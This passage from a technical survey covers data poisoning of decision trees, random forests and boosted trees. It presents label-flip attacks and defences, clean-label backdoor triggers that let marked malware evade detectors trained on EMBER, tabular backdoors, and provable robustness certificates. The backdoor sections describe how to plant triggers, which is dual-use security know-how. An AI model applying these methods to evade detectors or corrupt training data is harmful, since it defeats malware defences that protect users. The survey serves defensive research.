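| Musk2 | 0.88 | Early stopping | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.98 | Full search | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Wine | 0.98 | Early stopping | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | Full search | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | Early stopping | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | Full search | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
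| Breast Cancer | 0.97 | Early stopping | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The full search did more damage on three datasets, but early stopping did more on Musk2, which confirms that the greedy choice is not always best.

The most dramatic result is the fall in F1 score on Musk2 from 0.88 to 0.34, but the attack mislabelled about two-thirds of the musks. Only about 15 per cent of the molecules are musks, and the attack flipped 10 per cent of all labels, all of them on musks. The forest's accuracy fell from 96 to 88 per cent, while a model that never predicts "musk" would get about 85 per cent. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the poisoned forest recognised only about one musk in five.

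With so many musks mislabelled, even a crude choice of flips would do harm. The best attack that ignored the training process took seconds and lowered the score to 0.49. Timber lowered it by a further 0.15 by using information about the forest. The Breast Cancer dataset is more balanced, with about 37 per cent of its examples in the smaller class. There, the full search cut accuracy from 96 to 71 per cent by flipping 10 per cent of the labels.

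### Relabelling and voting as defences

The first defence tries to repair the labels before training. For each training point it finds the nearest 4, 8 or 12 neighbours, and if a large enough share of them have the same label, it gives the point that label too. The second defence uses a hash function to draw between 5 and 40 subsets of the training data, each with 2.5 to 20 per cent of the points. It trains a forest on each subset and lets the forests vote. (Such votes can also provide certificates, because one flip affects only the forests whose subsets contain the altered point.)

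Calzavara and colleagues chose the settings that gave each defence its highest F1 score on a validation set. On average, each defence raised the F1 score by 0.15 but left it 0.16 or 0.17 below the score for clean data. The results differed widely between datasets. On Breast Cancer, the defences undid almost all the damage, probably because the task is easy. A tree with a single split scores 0.95 on clean data. On Musk2, the F1 score was at most 0.56 for every combination of attack and defence.

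The high share of mislabelled musks may explain this. If a musk's neighbours are mostly other musks, most of them have the wrong label, and relabelling by neighbours can spread the error to musks whose labels were right. Voting has a similar problem, since about two-thirds of the musks in a random subset of the data are also mislabelled. The attacker chose the flips to damage an undefended forest, so an attacker who planned for the defence might do more damage.

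Voting works much better against random flips in both classes. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, compared one forest with a vote among up to 21 forests, each trained on a separate part of the data. With 35 per cent of Spambase's training labels flipped at random, the single forest was 77.5 per cent accurate and the 21 forests together were 90.2 per cent accurate. On clean data, the vote was less accurate than the single forest, at 90.1 per cent against 94.9.

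### Why boosted trees need a different attack

Timber depends on a label flip leaving most of the model unchanged. The trees in a random forest are independent, so Timber can update each one separately. In boosted trees, a flip changes the errors that the later trees are fitted to, even if every split in the first tree stays the same.

Suppose the first tree fits labels of 0 and 1 by squared error, and the model adds a tenth of the tree's output to its running prediction. If one leaf holds 20 points, flipping one of their labels from 0 to 1 moves the leaf's average by about 0.05 and the predictions for all 20 points by about 0.005. The second tree then has slightly different errors to fit for those 20 points, which may fall into several of its leaves, and each of those leaves passes the change on to more points. The starting prediction is typically the average of all labels, so the flip also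 shifts every point's error slightly before the first tree is fitted.

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the cascade effect in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, which studies ways to estimate how much each training point affects a given prediction. The fast methods treat every split as fixed, and the fastest also leave out most of the cascade. Their method, BoostIn, counts a training point's effect only in trees where the point and the input fall in the same leaf. BoostIn is an approximation, whereas Timber's sub-tree retraining is exact.

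Exact retraining may not be the best guide for an attacker. Brophy and colleagues tested these methods on 22 datasets and four boosting programs. Removing each point in turn and retraining necessarily found the single most influential point, but did poorly at finding an influential set. Removing one or very few points often caused small but significant changes in the trees' structure, and these changes reveal little about the effect of removing many points at once. Methods that held the splits fixed found more damaging sets. The 2025 paper on updating boosted trees in place found that one changed point usually leaves a node's best split unchanged. Both results could hold, since a boosted model can contain thousands of nodes and some splits may change even if each one rarely does.

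An attacker could use such estimates to choose which labels to flip, but unlike Timber's trials, the estimates are not guaranteed to match the true result of retraining. Calzavara and colleagues leave the extension to boosted trees for future work.

### Chosen flips and random flips

Random flips do much less harm than chosen ones because they are spread evenly. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, analyse what happens when each label flips independently with probability η. If a node has a share p of positive labels, that share becomes about p(1 − 2η) + η when the node holds many points. Its Gini impurity G becomes

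(1 − 2η)² G + 2η(1 − η)

The second term is the same for every node, so it cancels when the algorithm compares a node with its two sides. The gain from every candidate split is therefore multiplied by (1 − 2η)². With 10 per cent of labels flipped, each gain falls to 64 per cent of its old value, but the best split stays the same. The margin of a leaf's majority shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η, so the majority class doesn't change as long as η is below one half. Entropy doesn't have this exact property, though Ghosh and colleagues found in simulations that the best split by entropy usually stayed the same.

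The result assumes large nodes, and small leaves can still change by chance. For a leaf where the two labels' shares differ by ρ, Ghosh and colleagues show that the majority survives with probability at least 1 − δ if the leaf has at least

2 ln(1/δ) / (ρ²(1 − 2η)²)

points. For 95 per cent confidence under 10 per cent noise, a leaf split 95 to 5 needs 12 points. A leaf with the 12-to-9 ratio of the earlier example needs about 460. The bound is loose, so smaller leaves often survive as well.

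An invented example shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. A tree has 100 leaves with ten training points each, and all the points in a leaf have the same label. Reversing a leaf's majority takes six flips. If every label flips with probability 10 per cent, which averages 100 flips in total, the chance of six or more flips in a given leaf is about 1 in 7,000, so most likely no prediction changes. An attacker with 100 flips can reverse 16 leaves, even if the splits stay fixed.

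Experiments on Spambase show a similar gap. When Anisetti and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels at random, the forest's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 91.7 per cent. Timber's full search lowered accuracy from 94 to 81 per cent with the same share of flips. The comparison is rough because Anisetti and colleagues first balanced the classes and used different forests. They also altered the features of random training points, for example by setting values to zero, which had almost no effect on forests.

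### Why random flips harm some forests more than others

Leaf size explains some of the differences between experiments. When 30 per cent of the labels in Spambase were flipped at random, Anisetti and colleagues' forest lost 10.8 percentage points, while Ghosh and colleagues' lost only 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues required at least 50 training points in every leaf. Anisetti and colleagues used Weka, whose usual settings allow leaves with a single point, where one wrong label decides the tree's prediction. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed in a test on artificial data that trees with small leaves are not robust even with 20,000 training points. However, large leaves reduce accuracy on clean data, where Ghosh and colleagues' forest scored 91.8 per cent, about three points below Anisetti and colleagues' forest.

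The number of possible labels also matters. With up to 20 per cent of labels wrong at random, Khan and Abusaqer's forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points on MNIST, while logistic regression lost 7 points with 20 per cent wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the forest lost 0.7 points with 5 per cent of labels wrong and only 0.2 with 20 per cent, so these small losses are probably mostly chance. Both datasets have ten labels, so random errors are spread across nine wrong labels. Among images of one digit, 20 per cent noise leaves about 80 per cent with the right label and only about 2 per cent with each wrong one.

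With more than two classes, the correct label can still be the most common even when most labels are wrong. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), a forest that assigned DNA fragments to viruses began to change its predictions only when about 75 per cent of the training labels were wrong. With two classes, an error rate above 50 per cent would favour the wrong label.

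Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found that a forest sorting malware into seven families was much less resistant. They randomly flipped from 10 to 100 per cent of the labels in each family. The forest's accuracy started at about 98 per cent and fell almost linearly until about 60 per cent of the labels were wrong. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, hardly changed over that range. The wider range of flips therefore explains only part of the difference from Khan and Abusaqer's result, and having seven labels should still have given the forest some protection.

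One possible cause is that the trees made the same mistakes. Voting cancels errors only when they differ from tree to tree, and malware samples from one family may be so alike that many trees isolate the same mislabelled sample. Small leaves would make this worse, but Bhargava and Stamp do not report the leaf size or the number of trees. Such details seem to matter, judging by their boosted models. Two boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, gave almost identical results and declined much as the forest did, while a plain gradient boosting model was far more robust. Common default settings allow larger trees in XGBoost and LightGBM than in plain gradient boosting, which may explain the difference.

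## Hidden triggers in boosted-tree malware detectors

Timber lowers a forest's accuracy, which the owner may notice, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in malware detectors.

The detectors in the study examine a file without running it. They reduce the file to a list of features, such as its size and the number of web addresses it contains, and a trained model uses these to label it benign or malicious. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training, partly because harmless software is so varied. Many of these files come from platforms where anyone can submit one, and the platforms label each file by running several antivirus engines on it. Specialists would take far too long to check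 the files by hand.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker can contribute files but can't choose their labels. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, and antivirus engines correctly label them benign. If the detector learns to associate the trigger with that label, the attacker can later add it to malware.

### A leaf that ordinary files never reach

In a hypothetical example, a detector is a single tree trained on 1,000 files, half of them benign. The tree tests for a feature S, found in 490 of the malicious files and 10 of the benign ones. An attacker then contributes 10 benign files that have S. In these files, another feature has a value V that appears in no ordinary file.

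The S side of the tree now holds 20 benign and 490 malicious files, with a Gini score of 38.4. Splitting it on V lowers the score to 19.6, as much as a split that perfectly isolated the ten ordinary benign files would. If the algorithm chooses V, the tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | Benign/malicious in training | Prediction | Ordinary files among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No S | 490/10 | Benign | 500 |
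| S without V | 10/490 | Malicious | 500 |
| S with V | 10/0 | Benign | 0 |

The tree is 98 per cent accurate on ordinary files, the same as before the attack. But any of the 490 malicious files it detects would pass as benign if the attacker added V. A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem unless it included files with V. Removing the ten poisoned files from the training data would change the prediction for all 490 malicious files with V added, so those predictions are not pointwise robust to ten removals.

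Real triggers usually combine several feature values, each of which may occur in ordinary files. Boosted trees can learn the combination gradually. If the early trees give the poisoned files too high a malware score, later trees are built with splits that reduce the error. The poisoned files all share the trigger values, so a split on one of those values can correct the scores of many of them at once, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere if few ordinary files have similar values. Each such split lowers the malware score of any file with the trigger a little further.

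### Results on EMBER

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset that describes Windows programs with 2,351 features. The detector was a LightGBM model with 100 trees of up to 31 leaves, trained on 600,000 files, half of them benign. Without poisoning, it was about 98.6 per cent accurate.

The next table shows how much malware the poisoned detector still caught after the attacker added the trigger. It includes only malware that the clean detector recognised, so the figure without an attack would be 100 per cent. The results are averages over five runs of one of the strongest versions of the attack.

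| Poisoned files | Share of training data | 4-feature trigger | 8-feature trigger | 16-feature trigger | Accuracy on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 65.9% | 30.9% | 2.5% | 98.61–98.64% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 55.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 98.60–98.62% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 40.3% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 98.59–98.62% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 20.1% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 98.60–98.63% |

Accuracy on clean files barely changed, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.12 per cent to at most 1.21 per cent. The size of the trigger mattered at least as much as the number of poisoned files. Poisoning 1,500 files with a 16-feature trigger did far more damage than poisoning 12,000 files with a four-feature trigger. A neural network trained on the same data was harder to attack, and at 1 per cent poisoning it still caught 37 per cent of the malware carrying a 16-feature trigger.

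The attacker didn't need the victim's exact model or all of the training data. A trigger designed on the neural network reduced LightGBM's detection of marked malware by about 82 percentage points, again with 16 features and 1 per cent poisoning. Designing the trigger on a fifth of the training data changed the result by only about 4 points.

These attackers could set any feature to any value found in benign files, which is unrealistic. Many EMBER features are hashed summaries that are hard to control, and others depend on one another. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that they could reliably edit in a working program. When they restricted the trigger to those features and poisoned 1 per cent of the data, the detector missed 44 per cent of marked malware in the most successful of three attacks. This effect is much weaker than those in the table, but the miss rate is well above the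 clean detector's 1.7 per cent for ordinary malware.

Editing the files to add the trigger also caused some failures. Of 100 benign programs, 75 accepted the trigger, and all 75 still appeared benign when run in a test environment. Of 100 malicious programs, only 47 both accepted the trigger and still behaved maliciously. But an attacker can choose which files to use and needs to poison only a small share of the training data.

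Random forests are vulnerable too. In the same study, after 1.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, a forest recognised only 21 per cent of marked malicious PDF files on average. Khan and Abusaqer, who planted a white square in images of digits, also planted one in images of clothing. With 5 per cent poisoning, the trigger worked on 99 per cent of images, and the forest's accuracy on clean images did not change. Bagging gives little protection here because, when there are many poisoned points, nearly every tree's sample contains some of them.

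### Filtering out the poisoned files

A defender can try to find the poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on the files labelled benign, after reducing the data to its 32 most important features. The first groups similar files and removes many from suspicious clusters. The second, spectral signatures, scores files along the main direction in which the data vary and removes the top 15 per cent. The third, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags files that are isolated after only a few splits.

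The filters were tested against three kinds of trigger, each limited to the 17 editable features, using 6,000 poisoned files. The figures are the share of marked malware that LightGBM still caught.

| Values in the trigger | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 59% | 74% | 71% | 99% |
| Common, but weak evidence either way | 56% | 71% | 67% | 99% |
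| A combination found in real benign files | 83% | 84% | 79% | 84% |

The isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the first two cases, along with about 11,000 other benign files. But it found only 204 poisoned files when the trigger imitated real benign files. It also depended on the defender knowing that the attacker would use important features, and with all features included it found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. Clustering discarded more than 90,000 harmless files in every case, nearly a third of the benign training data.

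The hardest trigger to find was also the least effective, as the undefended detector still caught 83 per cent of the malware carrying it. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines this trade-off between blending in and working reliably. The trade-off can disappear when the attacker controls more features. When Severi and colleagues allowed 16 features from the full set, the imitating trigger worked on more than 99.9 per cent of malware with 1 per cent poisoning.

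A later defence comes from Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. It works in four steps:

1. Group the files labelled benign by their most important features.
2. Train a model on the largest group, which is probably clean, and on all the malware.
3. Add the groups that this model predicts best, retrain, and repeat.
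4. Discard groups that still look suspicious, then train the final detector on the rest.

The defence assumes that a model trained on clean data will mistake the poisoned files for malware, so their groups will be among the last to join. The test used LightGBM on a tenth of EMBER, with 0.5–4 per cent of the data poisoned. The best version reduced the attack's success rate from 25–99 per cent to 6–7 per cent for triggers that didn't imitate benign files, and from 4–49 per cent to below 2 per cent for those that did. About 2 per cent of benign files raised false alarms, roughly twice the rate of the original detector, although that detector had ten times as much training data.

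This is a large improvement, but Severi and colleagues offer no guarantee. An attacker who knows about the defence could add unimportant features to the trigger so that the poisoned files no longer cluster together, though this would probably make the attack less successful. Severi and colleagues ruled out existing defences that do give guarantees because those defences reduce the detector's performance too much, and security companies can tolerate very few false alarms.

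If a defender does identify the poisoned points, removing their influence is easier. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* describes an experiment that added poisoned data to an already trained boosted model, creating a backdoor that worked every time. Deleting those points' influence then reduced the trigger's success rate to that of a clean model.

### Income, banking and insurance data

Other kinds of tabular data are also vulnerable. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) presents a trigger that can change both numbers and categories, such as a person's age and occupation. The attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned rows, which the antivirus engines prevent in the malware case. This attack is more plausible when the victim downloads a ready-made dataset that the attacker has altered.

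CatBack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in most tests with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. The attacker designed the trigger on a neural network, but it succeeded about 94 to 100 per cent of the time on XGBoost across five datasets, including personal incomes, bank marketing and credit card fraud. Accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The attack also succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on models built by Google's automated training service, which gave no warning.

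Some of this success may come from the trigger itself rather than from poisoning. CatBack optimises the trigger to push a clean neural network towards the attacker's label, so it might also fool some clean XGBoost models. Boosted trees don't seem to need such an elaborate trigger. With 2 per cent poisoning, a trigger made of randomly chosen values fooled XGBoost 99.98 per cent of the time on the income data, compared with 99.51 per cent for CatBack. A third method, which sets three important features to their most common values, succeeded only 19 per cent of the time on that dataset but 99 per cent on the bank data, so rare values help in some cases but aren't always necessary.

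The isolation forest did much worse here than against the first two malware triggers. On the income data it flagged 520 rows, none of them among the 520 poisoned ones. Tajalli and colleagues keep the altered rows close to common values, which probably makes them hard to isolate.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, attacked two LightGBM models, one of which predicted the size of health insurance claims from about 11,000 training examples. Adding one invented customer with a falsely low claim to the training data roughly halved the model's prediction for that customer. Predictions also fell quickly for invented customers who shared only the trigger, such as a particular combination of disease, city and occupation. The model's overall error did not change noticeably.

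The attack mostly failed against the other model, which was trained to detect fraudulent car insurance claims. An attacker usually had to add at least 200 identical claims to about 12,000 real ones to change the prediction even for an exact copy. When the added claims shared only the trigger, even 1,000 of them did not create a working backdoor in LightGBM.

Kühlem and colleagues suggest that the fraud data contained fewer useful rare values and that the fraud model was simpler. The fraud model's settings support the second explanation. It required at least 170 training points in each leaf, while the health model required only 27. It also gave each fraudulent claim about 60 times the weight of a legitimate one, so the added claims, all labelled legitimate, had little influence on training.

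Leaf size may also explain why raising the maximum number of leaves per tree from 52 to 150 had no notable effect on the fraud model's robustness. Each tree trained on only about 36 per cent of the data, enough for roughly 30 leaves of 170 points, so the limit of 52 probably never applied. When Kühlem and colleagues reduced the minimum leaf size to 20 and allowed more leaves and more trees, the model became far easier to attack.

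Newer models called tabular foundation models learn from many datasets in advance, so they don't need separate training for each task. They receive labelled examples at the time of use, and an attacker can poison those examples. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered 10 of the 2,000 examples given to two such models. The attack had a 96 to 100 per cent success rate on network intrusion data, with little change in clean accuracy.

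## Proving that a tree's prediction survives the removal of training points

A filter like Severi and colleagues' can discard most of the poisoned files, but a detector's owner may still be unsure about any particular prediction. Drews and colleagues leave the data and the learning algorithm as they are and try to prove that no attack within a given budget could have changed the prediction for one input. Their tool, Antidote, was the first to produce such proofs for decision-tree learners.

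The budget n counts points that an attacker may already have added, so the perturbed set contains every version of the training set with up to n points removed. Drews and colleagues explain the method on the thirteen points from the first section, with a tree that may use only one split. The tree tests x ≤ 10, and an input of 5 reaches the leaf with seven white points and two black ones. If an attacker may have added up to two of the thirteen points, the prediction can be checked directly by training a tree on each of the 92 possible clean sets. All 92 trees predict white because, whichever points are removed, no other test is better than x ≤ 10 and the leaf keeps at least five white points and at most two black ones.

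Checking every possible training set is infeasible on real data. Removing up to 50 images from a dataset of 13,007 handwritten digits can produce about 10¹⁴¹ different training sets.

### Following one input through a symbolic training set

Antidote avoids most of this work by ignoring the parts of the tree that the input never reaches. The prediction for x depends only on the splits along x's path to a leaf. Drews and colleagues therefore use a learner that finds the best split, keeps only the training points on x's side of it, and repeats. When it reaches the depth limit or has nothing left to split, the remaining points are those in x's leaf, and their majority label is the full tree's prediction for x. Antidote then needs to describe only the sets of points that could end up in x's leaf, which is much easier than describing every tree that could result. *Beautiful Symbolic Abstractions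 for Safe and Secure Machine Learning*, a commentary published alongside the paper, identifies handling one input at a time as a key idea.

Antidote also trains on all the possible sets at once. It stores them as a pair (T, n), which represents every set made by removing at most n points from T. For the thirteen points and n = 2, the pair represents 92 training sets but takes only as much memory as one set and a number.

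Training on such a pair requires abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification. The designer replaces each operation of a program with one that works on a description of many values. The new operation must cover every result that the original could give for any of those values, and it may cover some impossible results as well. Antidote runs the tree learner in this form:

1. Start with the pair (T, n).
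2. For each candidate split, calculate the range of scores it could have.
3. Keep every split that could be the best.
4. For each split kept, discard the training points on the other side from x.
5. Either merge the resulting pairs into one or keep them as separate cases.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to the depth limit, then calculate the range of each label's share of the remaining points.

If the lowest possible share of one label is above the highest possible share of every other label, the prediction is robust.

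When x passes the test φ, step 4 discards the points that fail it, which turns (T, n) into (T_φ, min(n, |T_φ|)). The budget doesn't shrink in proportion to the data, because all n missing points could have been on x's side. The learner stops early when all the labels at a node agree. If n or fewer removals could leave a node with only one label, Antidote includes the case in which training stopped there.

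### Ranges for shares and scores

Suppose cᵢ of the points in T have label i. After up to n removals, Antidote puts that label's share in the interval

[ max(0, cᵢ − n) / |T| , min(cᵢ, |T| − n) / (|T| − n) ]

For the leaf with seven white and two black points and n = 2, this gives a share of 5/9 to 1 for white and 0 to 2/7 for black. The upper bound for white is right, because removing both black points leaves only white ones. But the lower bound is too low, because the smallest possible white share is 5/7, when two white points are removed.

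The error comes from treating the numerator and denominator as independent. The number of white points is between 5 and 7, and the size of the leaf is between 7 and 9. Interval arithmetic takes the worst combination, 5/9, which subtracts the two missing points from the number of white points but not from the total.

With two removals, the proof still succeeds despite the error, because white's lower bound of 5/9 is well above black's upper bound of 2/7. With four removals, white's interval starts at 3/9 and black's ends at 2/5, so the intervals overlap and the proof fails. But even the worst four removals would leave three white points and two black ones, so the leaf would still predict white.

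Calculating split scores takes more arithmetic, and the errors grow. A label whose share lies between l and u contributes between l(1 − u) and u(1 − l) to the Gini impurity. Antidote adds these contributions for each side of the split, multiplies each sum by the range of possible sizes for that side, and adds the two results. It then finds the lowest upper bound among the splits and keeps every split whose lower bound is no higher than that.

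Working through the thirteen-point example by hand shows how loose these ranges can be. This table compares two splits when at most one point is missing:

| Split | Score on all 13 points | True range | Range by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 10 | 3.11 | 1.75–3.11 | 1.33–5.63 |
| x ≤ 4 | 6.40 | 5.50–6.40 | 3.05–9.96 |

Removing one point can never make x ≤ 4 the better split. But the two ranges overlap, since 3.05 is below 5.63, so the method has to keep x ≤ 4 as a possible split. Under that split, an input of 5 falls in a leaf with four white and four black points, where removing one point decides the majority. These formulas therefore fail to prove that the prediction survives even one removal, although it survives any two. Replacing bounds such as 5/9 with exact shares narrows the ranges to 1.50–3.94 and 3.57–8.97, which still overlap.

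The method works better when the budget is a small fraction of the data. One point in thirteen is almost 8 per cent. With 100 copies of each point and one removal, the two ranges become about 309–313 and 636–643, so only x ≤ 10 remains and the proof succeeds.

### Merging cases or keeping them apart

When several splits survive, each leaves a different set of points on x's side. The cheap version of Antidote merges them into one pair. For (T₁, n₁) and (T₂, n₂), the merged pair has T₁ ∪ T₂ as its points, and its budget is

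max( |T₁ \ T₂| + n₂ , |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁ )

This budget is large enough to recover either of the original sets by removing points from the union.

Drews and colleagues give an example in which nine of the thirteen points remain, from 0 to 10, with a budget of one removal. The input is 4, and the splits x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 are both still possible. If the tree uses x ≤ 4, the points from 0 to 4 stay. If it uses x ≤ 3, the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 stay. Merging the two cases gives all nine points again and raises the budget from 1 to 5. The merged case represents 382 sets of points, compared with 12 for the two separate cases, and almost all of the extra sets are impossible.

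The other version keeps a list of separate pairs and requires the same label to win in every one. It can prove more, but the time and memory it needs may grow exponentially with depth. If ten splits survived at every node, the list would hold 10 pairs after one level and 10,000 after four. The less precise version can therefore still be useful when this one runs out of time or memory.

### Why a failed proof settles nothing

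The method is sound, meaning that a verdict of "robust" is always right, because every step covers all the outcomes that could occur. The true best split for each possible training set is among the splits kept, the true set of points in x's leaf is among those described, and the true share of each label lies in its interval. If white's lowest share is above black's highest, the tree predicts white for x on every training set in the perturbed set. The method is not complete, meaning that it fails to prove that some robust predictions are robust.

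Loose arithmetic and merging are two reasons for this. A third applies even when the cases stay separate and the arithmetic is exact. After a split, the pair (T_φ, n) includes subsets on which the learner would never have chosen φ. In the 27-point example from the first section, removing one point from outside the new leaf makes the learner switch from A to B. That removal uses up an attacker's budget of one, but Antidote still allows for another removal inside the leaf. In effect, it allows the attacker the full budget again at every level of the tree.

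A failed proof can mean that an attack exists, that the intervals were too wide, or that the computer ran out of time or memory, and the output doesn't show which. Treating every unproved prediction as vulnerable means rejecting many stable ones, though that may be the right policy for a medical diagnosis or a loan.

### Flowers, tumours and digits

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on Iris, two breast tumour datasets, and two versions of a task that separates handwritten ones from sevens, one in greyscale and the other in black and white. The trees had depths from 1 to 4. For each input, the budget started at one removal and doubled as long as Antidote could still prove that the prediction would not change. Each attempt had a one-hour limit, and a prediction counted as proved if either version of the method succeeded.

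In the main result, for trees of depth 2 on the grey-level digits, Antidote proved that the predictions for 38 of 100 test images would have been the same if an attacker had contributed up to 64 of the 13,007 training images. Those proofs took about 800 seconds each on average and covered some 10¹⁷⁴ training sets. For one image of a seven, it proved robustness to 192 poisoned images in 90 seconds. A budget of 64 is only 0.5 per cent of the training data, and the other 62 test images remain undecided at that level. Still, the proofs show that small changes to the training data do not always change a tree's predictions, so the reputation of trees for instability needs some qualification.

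Depth and the size of the budget had the largest effect on both success and running time. Each extra level adds another round of approximate arithmetic, and the more precise version may have to follow many more cases. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that in earlier analysis of ordinary trees, a budget of only four samples often reduced the guaranteed accuracy to zero at depth 4. The analysis could not guarantee any correct predictions in those cases, but this doesn't mean that four poisoned samples could make every prediction wrong.

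Even a successful proof covers only one input, one training set and a single tree that is shallow by practical standards. A bank that wanted to check a thousand loan decisions would have to run the analysis a thousand times, and repeat them all after each retraining.

### Changed labels and missing records

Removal covers only the case in which someone has added false records. Meyer and colleagues extended the tool to changed labels and to records that should be in the data but are missing. The missing records could have any features, but intervals still work because a leaf's prediction depends only on counts. For a budget of n and a node with s points, of which c have the label in question, the share of that label lies in one of these ranges:

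| Alteration | Lowest share | Highest share | White's share in the 7-to-2 leaf, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | (c − n) / (s − n) | c / (s − n) | 5/7 to 1 |
| Insertion | c / (s + n) | (c + n) / (s + n) | 7/11 to 9/11 |
| Label flip | (c − n) / s | (c + n) / s | 5/9 to 1 |

The table assumes enough points of each label to remove or flip. If there are too few, the formulas use the number available. Meyer and colleagues prove that each of these intervals is exact, so their version corrects the bound of 5/9 for removals. That bound is correct for two flips, because a flipped point stays in the leaf. The scores are still approximate, because they come from ordinary interval arithmetic on the shares.

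Each split also sends an inserted point to one side, so when the analysis follows x through a test, it allows only new points that go to the same side as x. However, the proof takes its candidate tests from a fixed list, so a learner that also tried thresholds derived from the inserted points might choose a split that the proof does not cover.

The user can restrict the alterations to part of the data, for example by assuming that up to 1 per cent of the women in a personnel file wrongly received a poor evaluation. The user can also combine several kinds of alteration, such as wrong labels in one group and missing records in another. The analysis then inserts points first, flips labels second and removes points last. Meyer and colleagues prove that this order covers every dataset the other orders could produce, because it allows newly inserted points to be flipped or removed. The intervals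 for combined alterations are valid but no longer exact.

They tested three datasets about people: Drug Consumption, COMPAS (reoffending) and Adult Income. The trees had one level of splits for the first two and two levels for Adult Income, since a further level would have added at most one percentage point of accuracy. The trees' accuracy was 76, 64 and 83 per cent respectively. The next table gives the percentage of test cases proved robust at each budget, stated as a share of the training data.

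| Dataset | Training examples | Alteration | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | Insertions | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | Flips | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | Insertions | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | Flips | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | Insertions | 86.9 | 60.9 | out of memory |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | Flips | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |

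The rates often stay level and then fall suddenly, probably because a tree with one split puts many people in the same leaf, so their predictions pass or fail together.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the best first split separates the labels. On Adult Income that split left an average impurity of 0.30, compared with 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS. These figures fit the poor results on COMPAS but don't explain why Adult Income did worse than Drug Consumption. The second level of splits is a likely reason.

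The share of proved predictions fell as trees got deeper. On Drug Consumption, with 0.1 per cent of labels flipped (a single label), it was 94.5 per cent at depth 1, 83.8 per cent at depth 2 and 8.5 per cent at depth 3. On COMPAS it fell from 71.5 to 51.5 and then 34.0 per cent. Some of this decline reflects real fragility. If a split halves the data, an attacker who uses the whole budget on one side alters twice as large a share of the points there. But counting the budget again at each split and at the leaf also contributes to the decline, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

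On COMPAS, the proofs covered 71.5 per cent of cases with a budget of 0.1 per cent flips, but 52.9 per cent with a budget of 0.1 per cent removals plus 0.1 per cent insertions, even though each flip counts as one removal and one insertion. An attacker who can remove one point and insert a different one has more freedom than one who must leave the features unchanged. The looser intervals for combined alterations may also account for part of the gap.

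Time and memory limited the larger problems. On Adult Income, checking one test case took 0.6 seconds against flips of up to 0.1 per cent, but nearly an hour and a half and 60 gigabytes of memory against flips of up to 0.6 per cent. The other datasets usually needed less than a tenth of a second. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct feature values, each of which adds a candidate split, while Drug Consumption has 219 and COMPAS has 53. The type of feature may therefore affect time and memory more than the number of records does. On black-and-white digits, where each pixel offers only one test, the predictions of depth-2 trees were proven to survive insertions of 1 per cent, or about 130 images, for 68 per cent of test images.

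### Whose predictions have a proof

On COMPAS, when up to 0.4 per cent of training labels could be flipped, Meyer and colleagues could prove robustness for 50.4 per cent of White women, 38.8 per cent of White men and no Black defendants. The same first split was best for every group, but it separated the labels less well for Black defendants, with an impurity of 0.46 compared with 0.41 for White women.

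A prediction may be stable even when no proof is found, so Meyer and colleagues also looked for actual changes in predictions by flipping labels at random and retraining. With 3 per cent of labels flipped, they found changes for 50 per cent of Black women, 37 per cent of Black men, 29 per cent of White women and 27 per cent of White men. The test used only 100 people, so the figures for each group are rough, but they are consistent with the pattern in the proofs. Predictions about Black defendants do seem more fragile, and the gap is unlikely to come from the approximations alone.

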